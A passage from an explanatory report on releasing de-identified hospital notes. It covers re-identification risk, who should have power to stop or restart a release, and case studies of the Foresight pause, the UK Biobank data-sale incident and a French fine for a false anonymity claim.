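The population data should show how many people share a combination of details, such as an age group, an occupation and a disease. The right population depends on what the recipient knows. Someone who doesn't know whether Hale was ever a patient has to consider everyone in the area, but a neighbour who saw the ambulance needs to consider only the hospital's patients. It is safer to count the smaller group. These counts and any simulated attack require real identities, so the work has to be done inside the hospital.

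The reviewer also needs to know what other data the recipient holds, whether they can import it, where they work and whether people will read the text. Hale's notes might be acceptable for a distant team that runs software in a secure environment, but not for a public website or a college near Millbrook. UK oversight committees already review projects individually. Jiang and colleagues, who think perfect de-identification is impossible, agree with Ford and colleagues that access controls should match the risk.

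People who read single notes can still help by escalating unusual events to the release reviewer, who could then search the local news and check the patient's other notes. For a large archive, software could also rank patients by how few others share their details, and the reviewer could read the complete records of the highest-ranked patients. Reading the records of 100 patients, at ten notes each, would take about 24 hours.

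A small change is often enough. Replacing the mention of the stage collapse with "after a fall" would lose little that most researchers need. The reviewer could also remove the link between Hale's notes, leave her records out, or restrict the release to a secure environment. Leaving patients out should be a last resort, since patients with rare diseases may be the ones a study needs most.

Under US law, hospitals have more reason to appoint such a reviewer if they use Expert Determination than if they use Safe Harbor. Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" rule also covers free text, as the legal news site Mondaq notes, but a hospital that never examines its records as a whole may never gain that knowledge, so the rule does little to encourage hospitals to look. Expert Determination requires the expert to consider whether the recipient could match the data to a source that names people.

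Even then, the expert may underestimate the risk of re-identification in a case like Hale's. Health Law Advisor's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI* describes demographic details as high risk because they may match public records. It describes clinical features and the timing of events as much lower risk. That is reasonable if the attacker is working from a voter list, but Hale's neighbours already know when she fell and could use the timing to recognise her record.

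## Who can reject a release or stop the system

Suppose the person who reviews the whole release reads about the stage collapse and decides that Margaret Hale's note should not go out. Unless the hospital has given this person authority over the release, they can only warn someone else and hope the warning arrives before the data are released. A reviewer who keeps finding "Millbrook" in notes from one clinic has the same problem.

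Nobody seems to have run an experiment on who should have the authority to reject a release or stop the system. The evidence comes from laws, a few organisations' working arrangements and two large projects that publicly stopped. It supports letting the first reviewer who finds a fault stop a release alone, and requiring a second person to agree before it restarts. It gives much less support to letting one reviewer shut down a whole research platform.

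### Five powers

Stopping a release can mean several things, and they need different people.

| Power | Example | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a record | Remove "Millbrook" from Hale's note | Any reviewer |
| Reject a batch | Hold back every note from Hale's clinic | The reviewer who finds the fault |
| Suspend the system | Stop all processing, or close the platform to all researchers | A named officer of the data custodian, or a regulator |
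| Revoke a recipient's access | Close the account of a team that shared a password | The data custodian, or a public access body |
| Order recall or deletion | Make every recipient delete the notes and confirm it | The data custodian under a contract, or a regulator under the law |

A reviewer who sees a pattern of errors also needs the power to reject the batch, because correcting one note does not fix the others. Acceptance rules agreed before a sample review cover routine cases, but a reviewer may find a problem that the rules do not cover.

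Suspending the system affects researchers who have done nothing wrong, so a senior person at the custodian should make that decision, with a deputy to cover nights and holidays. A contractor that runs the software should also be able to halt it, just as the software halts itself when a detector crashes. The decision to restart should not be left to the contractor alone, which may be losing money while the system is down.

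An oversight committee is well placed to decide which projects may begin and which should end, but if it meets only once a month, it can't act in time to stop an imminent release.

Recall is the weakest of the five powers because it depends on the recipients' cooperation. HIPAA does not require US hospitals to sign agreements with recipients of de-identified records, so a hospital may have no right to recall the records unless it wrote that right into a contract. In the EU, a regulator can order an organisation to erase personal data, but the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. If a name was missed, the regulator could have the power to order the notes erased, but recipients may have copied them by then.

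### What the EU's access bodies may do

In the EU, public bodies will take over some of the powers to reject a release or stop the system. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space, requires each member state to have at least one health data access body. Researchers will apply to this body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment, from which they can download only non-personal data. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

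If an access body finds that a permit holder has broken the rules, it may revoke the permit, stop the processing and exclude the holder from access for up to five years. It must tell the holder what it found and allow up to four weeks for a response. It can also impose fines, which for the most serious breaches, such as re-identifying patients, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

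The regulation also leaves hospitals less free to refuse. When an access body asks for data, the hospital normally has three months to supply it, and the body can charge a penalty for each day of delay. A hospital whose reviewer rejects a batch may therefore have to show that it is fixing a fault, not obstructing the project. It should keep a dated record of what the reviewer found and what staff did about it.

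Ending access should be easier under this scheme than it is now, because the data stay where the access body can control them. The access body can close an account without asking a research team to search its computers for copies.

### Committees and joint checks

South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust, runs a research database of de-identified patient records called CRIS (Clinical Record Interactive Search). A patient-led committee oversees its use and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian. Every NHS organisation has a Guardian, a senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential.

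Patients on such a committee can ask whether they would want their own records used for a project, which a leak rate doesn't measure. But they judge proposals, not individual notes, so they would learn about "Millbrook" only if a reviewer told them. The link to the Guardian helps because the Guardian can hear from both the committee and the reviewers, and can act between meetings.

Akrivia Health, a company that provides similar databases to NHS trusts, relies on local committees. Each trust can decide about its own patients, and a trust that finds leaks can withdraw without first persuading the others. But a local committee has authority over only its own trust, even when a fault in shared software affects them all. The company should therefore have a duty to warn all the trusts when one finds a fault.

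Dandelion Health, a US company that supplies hospital data for developing AI, checks the de-identified output jointly with the hospital and discards output that fails. This makes rejection routine, since nobody has to argue for it. The joint check also includes people who know the local names. The hospital should still keep the original notes and process them again after fixing the software, since leaving them out could bias the data.

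### The pause of Foresight

Two recent stops in the UK, neither caused by a missed identifier, show how these powers work under pressure. One started with an objection to how NHS England was using the data, and the other with people taking data they had no right to take.

Foresight is an AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, including hospital admissions and vaccinations but not yet doctors' notes. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, as reported in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). A joint IT committee of two doctors' organisations, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, had complained that nobody had told it the project was training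 the model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research.

The committee had no power to stop the project. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause while its own data protection officer reviewed the project. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected partly because GPs are data controllers, the people legally responsible for their patients' records (RCGP, 2025).

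This complaint was about whether the agreed purpose covered training an AI model, which better de-identification would not have settled. The researchers worked in a secure environment, NHS staff checked results before they left it, and a GP advisory group had reviewed the data use agreement. A reviewer looking for names has no reason to ask about purpose, so a hospital should tell its reviewers what each release is for and let them stop it if the purpose looks wrong.

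The pause was simple to carry out because the data and the trained model were both inside NHS England's environment, so nobody had to return or delete anything. Ending the pause has proved harder. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as "currently paused" in July 2026, a year after the page was last edited, and gave no date for a decision. Without a deadline, a pause can become a cancellation that nobody has decided on. It would be better to set a deadline at the start of the pause, by which a named person must restart the project, extend the pause with reasons or end the work.

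### Nine days at UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, which researchers around the world analyse on its online platform. UK Biobank removes names, addresses and NHS numbers, and does not release unedited free text. On 14 April 2026, someone e-mailed it anonymously to warn that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff found more than 160 related listings. Most offered analysis services or published statistics, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants.

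The fullest account is an oversight committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June. In two of the three cases, the hospital involved said someone not registered on its project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data and then downloaded them. Since 2024, the platform had blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a file of "results" contained participants' data. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data from these listings.

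| Date in April 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | The tip-off arrives, and a response team meets within two hours |
| 15 | Staff confirm that the listings are real and tell the chief executive |
| 17 | UK Biobank writes to three Chinese institutions and notifies the Information Commissioner |
| 20 | It tells the government |
| 21 | It tells its full board |
| 23 | It suspends the platform for all researchers |

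The response team acted quickly, but the platform and the route by which the data had left stayed open for nine days. It is unclear whether anyone on the team could have closed them alone. It is also unclear who first proposed the suspension, because the committee writes in one passage that UK Biobank acted at the government's request and in another that UK Biobank suggested the step itself.

The committee found that executives had told the board too late. A standing committee of the board must now hear of such incidents within 24 hours. This is an improvement, but it does not itself give anyone the power to act while the board is being informed. A narrower stop might have been enough for those first days. UK Biobank's later plan for reopening lets researchers analyse data without downloading anything, so most of the research might have continued if all downloads had been blocked on 14 April.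 The platform may not have had a way to do this at the time. A hospital should make sure that its own system can block all downloads while other work continues.

The committee is frank about these failings, but it was not fully independent. Its chairman also leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who is also the data protection officer and was one of the executives it interviewed. The committee also warns that much of its account relies on what the hospitals said, which UK Biobank could not verify.

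### Revoking access and getting data back

UK Biobank banned the hospitals linked to the three listings. It identified them by matching the coded participant numbers to the project that had received them, in two cases using only a seller's screenshots. A hospital that shares notes could do the same by using different surrogates for each recipient. If Hale were "Joan Pryce" in one team's copy and "Alice Marsh" in another's, the hospital could tell from a stolen note which team had lost it.

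UK Biobank banned two of the hospitals before it could explain how codes from their shared project had ended up in a listing, and it may revisit the ban when its investigation ends. Acting first seems reasonable when more data might leave in the meantime, but it is hard on researchers at those hospitals who did nothing wrong. In a separate case, described on its website, UK Biobank suspended access for a major US university because one researcher had been careless with the data. Sanctions on a whole institution give it a reason to supervise its staff, but a custodian that uses them should offer a quick appeal.

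Getting data back has been much harder than closing accounts. From 2012 to mid-2024, UK Biobank sent copies of its data to researchers on more than 4,000 projects. Their contracts require them to delete the data when a project ends, but about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they did. UK Biobank can't delete the copies itself, but it has a right to audit the institutions and now plans to do so where the risk is greatest.

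About 200 institutions also have exemptions from the rule that researchers must work on the platform. In March 2026, a month before the incident, the campaign group medConfidential complained that participants could not see which projects were exempt (medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026)). A custodian that intends to recall data has to know who holds them, and publishing a list of exemptions lets other people notice mistakes in it, although it would not have prevented the listings.

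A deletion order may also have to cover AI models. The oversight committee warns that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. If a research team has trained a model on a million notes and the hospital then discovers 80,000 leaks, deleting the notes will not remove what the model has memorised. The hospital and the team should settle in advance, in their agreement, whether the hospital can require the team to withdraw or retrain the model.

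### Eighty people to check what leaves

The committee said that the platform should not reopen until UK Biobank could check what researchers take out of it. Other secure research environments have so far relied on staff to review each request to export a file, according to the tender notice for UK Biobank's automated system (UK Biobank, 2026). But UK Biobank estimates that it would need at least 80 full-time staff to do the same, because nearly 5,000 researchers use its platform every month.

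If each person worked 150 hours a month, 80 people would have about 2.4 hours a month for each researcher. That does not seem excessive, since one researcher may export many large files. At 1,800 hours a year each, the team would work 144,000 hours, almost six times what one person would need to read the million notes. At the $50 an hour used earlier, this would cost $7.2 million a year. UK Biobank made the estimate of 80 people while arguing for an automated system, so an outside check would be useful. UK Biobank could also reduce the work by limiting how often or how much each researcher may export.

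The automated system has two parts, an "airlock" that holds every outgoing file and AI software that decides whether the file contains participants' data. UK Biobank has given several dates for it. Its website gives a target of around the end of 2026, while the summary of the oversight report gives early 2027. The detailed timetable in the same report lists the airlock for October or November 2026 and the AI software for between April and June 2027. The last of these dates is probably the safest to plan around. Like the guard in the Greek software, the new system will need a test of how many real leaks it catches, with people reading some of the files it passes.

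*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice to researchers from UK Biobank's chief executive, set out a phased return from September. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. A small manual check would follow later in the year, and then the automated check.

### Who had to agree to the restart

UK Biobank could close its Research Analysis Platform (UKB-RAP) within hours of the decision, but it can't reopen it alone. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions: outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the government bodies that supply health records must be satisfied, and each research team and its institution must have completed their training, annual reports and deletions.

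The platform did not reopen by the September date. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health data controllers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November. By then the platform had been closed for more than six months. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages.

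The suppliers' consent matters in practice. Digital Health News' *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported in February that NHS England would be legally liable for the GP records that UK Biobank's researchers use. NHS England, the government and UK Biobank had agreed in 2025 that no GP data would go onto the platform until the platform had an output check. This refusal was well placed because it came before the release, but it did not protect the data already on the platform.

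An ethics committee also has some power. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, UK Biobank gives researchers access under a general approval from such a committee, on the condition that its vetting process is followed. The approval was due for review in April 2026, the month of the incident, but UK Biobank asked for and received a six-month extension. These reviews happen every five years, so they are useful for changing the rules but too slow to deal with a fault.

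### Who answers for a wrong claim of anonymity

A company that wrongly treats its data as anonymous can't avoid liability by blaming the software or the person who signed the certificate. In September 2024, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. The company sells software to doctors' practices and collected patient data from some of them, which its customers used for studies. It treated the data as anonymous, but CNIL found that they were only pseudonymised because a unique code linked each patient's records over time. The company therefore needed a legal authorisation that it did not have. Italy's data protection authority has also reportedly fined IQVIA, a large health data company, in a case about whether patient data were anonymous.

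The French case resembles the link between Hale's notes. Neither "Joan Pryce" nor a patient code is a leak on its own, and a reviewer who read one record at a time would have found nothing wrong. The important decision was to call the whole collection anonymous, and the organisation that made it for its own purposes was held responsible. A hospital should therefore have a named person sign any claim that data are anonymous, and give that person the power to withdraw it. If a contractor de-identifies the notes on the hospital's behalf, the hospital will usually remain responsible, whatever the contractor has promised.

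Wrongly claiming that data are anonymous also weakens the other powers, because an organisation that believes the claim may see no reason to keep a list of recipients or require them by contract to delete the data. UK Biobank calls its data pseudonymised, which is less reassuring but left it with enforceable contracts and a clear duty to notify the regulator.

### One person to stop, two to restart

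The argument for letting the first reviewer stop a release alone rests on four premises:

1. A hospital can reverse a stop but can't reliably reverse a release.
2. Waiting for permission lets more notes out.
3. The reviewer who finds a fault will sometimes be wrong, but a short, unnecessary stop costs little.
4. A mistaken restart can cost as much as the original fault, and there is usually time for someone to check it.

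UK Biobank's 700 unconfirmed deletions are good evidence that a release is harder to reverse than a stop. If the hospital stops a release, it can send the same notes the next day, but it may never find every copy of a note it has already sent out. A stop can still have permanent effects, such as causing a student to miss a deadline.

The harm from waiting for a manager depends on how often a hospital releases notes. Providence expected to process at least 100,000 notes a day. If it released them as they were ready and a new fault left a name in 2% of them, each day spent looking for a manager would expose another 2,000 notes. A hospital that releases one batch a year has until the release date to stop it, so a reviewer who finds the fault the evening before needs to be able to stop the release that night.

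The cost of unnecessary stops is the premise most open to doubt, and simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let q be the chance that the fault is real, L the harm from releasing a faulty batch and D the cost of delaying a good one. If a stop prevents all the harm, it is the better choice when

> q × L > (1 − q) × D, or q > D / (D + L)

If releasing a faulty batch would do 20 times as much harm as delaying it by a day, the reviewer should stop the batch whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Few managers would halt a release over a 5% chance of a fault, which is a good reason to let the reviewer stop it without having to persuade a manager first.

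The same formula gives a different answer for a whole platform. Closing UK Biobank's platform interrupts thousands of researchers. If the delay would do as much harm as a real fault likely would, closing is worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault exceeds 50%. So one reviewer should be able to hold a batch or block new exports for a short time, but a longer or wider suspension should require a senior officer. The values of D and L will be guesses, but a hospital can agree on rough estimates before an emergency.

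The junior doctors who read nursing notes can illustrate why restarting is different. A single doctor missed 19% of the identifiers, and when two doctors read the same notes, about 6% got past both. Suppose reviewers miss faults in a batch at the same rates.

| Rule | Chance that a faulty batch goes out |
|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 19% |
| Two reviewers, and either can stop it | 6% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to stop it | 32% |

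Requiring two people to agree on a stop is worse than having only one reviewer, because the batch goes out if either of them misses the fault. Requiring two people to agree on a restart has the opposite effect, because the batch is held if either still sees a problem. The percentages are only illustrative, since noticing a fault in a batch differs from noticing a name in a note, but the ranking would be the same for any pair of imperfect reviewers.

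The second person should see what the reviewer found, what the developers changed and the result of a fresh sample, because merely countersigning adds little. They should not work for the team waiting for the data or the contractor that made the repair. In a small hospital, the Caldicott Guardian or the privacy officer could do this. The other person approving the restart should normally be the reviewer who called the stop, because they know best what the fault looked like. If that reviewer is away or the two disagree, the decision should go to the custodian's named officer, who must record the reasons for restarting.

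Software could check much of the repair, but passing its tests is not enough reason to let the system restart itself, because the tests cover only faults that someone foresaw. They would not have covered the GPs' objection to Foresight. The public may also prefer to have people involved. The 2020 citizens' jury slightly preferred people and software working together to either alone, although it was asked about removing identifiers, not restarting a system. That preference fits an arrangement in which either software or a person can stop a release but people decide when it resumes.

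### Delay, false alarms and pressure on staff

The most serious objection to stopping the system is that it delays research. When UK Biobank suspended its platform, it notified 28,582 researchers and terminated running analyses. Researchers wrote of missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank at first expected to reopen in early May, which made planning harder. It later extended all projects by six months and did not charge for storage during the closure, but it could not make up for the lost time. Patients may also be worse off if a useful finding is delayed.

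This is a strong argument against suspending everything for a long time, but a weaker one against letting one reviewer hold one batch. Most of UK Biobank's delay came after the stop, because it had to build and test a control the platform had never had. A system with a working output check could have restarted sooner. Researchers also seem to accept a stop more readily than uncertainty about when it will end. UK Biobank's own analysis of their messages found that they understood the need for the suspension but were losing patience with the lack of a timetable. A hospital that stops a release should tell the recipients the same day what is delayed and when to expect the next update.

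Needless stops are also a danger. A reviewer who stops a release because a story sounds familiar will often be wrong, as the ward doctors were. The hospital should have someone check each stop quickly, for example within one working day, rather than require stronger grounds for stopping. If a reviewer wrongly holds one batch a month and each hold lasts a day, the project loses 12 days a year. If the check takes a week, the project loses 12 weeks, and people will start asking reviewers to keep quiet. The hospital should count the stops and how many were justified. If nearly all are false alarms, the reviewers probably need better information about the population or the recipients. If a reviewer never stops anything, the hospital can plant faults to test whether the reviewer is missing problems or there are none to find.

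Pressure on junior staff may be the hardest problem to solve with a rule. A reviewer may be an assistant on a short contract, and the person waiting for the data may be a professor with a grant deadline. The power to stop a release is of little use to a reviewer who expects to be punished for using it. UK Biobank learned of the listings from a person who asked for anonymity, and a second warning, about a training company, came from someone who withheld their name. An independent expert who reviewed the response thought UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the first tip-off.

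Some protections for reviewers are easy to put in place. A reviewer can press a "hold" button without first writing a justification, and the hospital can tell recipients that it has stopped the release without saying who stopped it. Reviewers should report to the custodian's privacy office, not to the research team. Their manager should judge them on whether they had a reasonable suspicion, not on whether the fault turned out to be real. If a senior person wants to release the notes anyway, that person should have to sign for the decision, so that the reviewer no longer bears the risk of being wrong.
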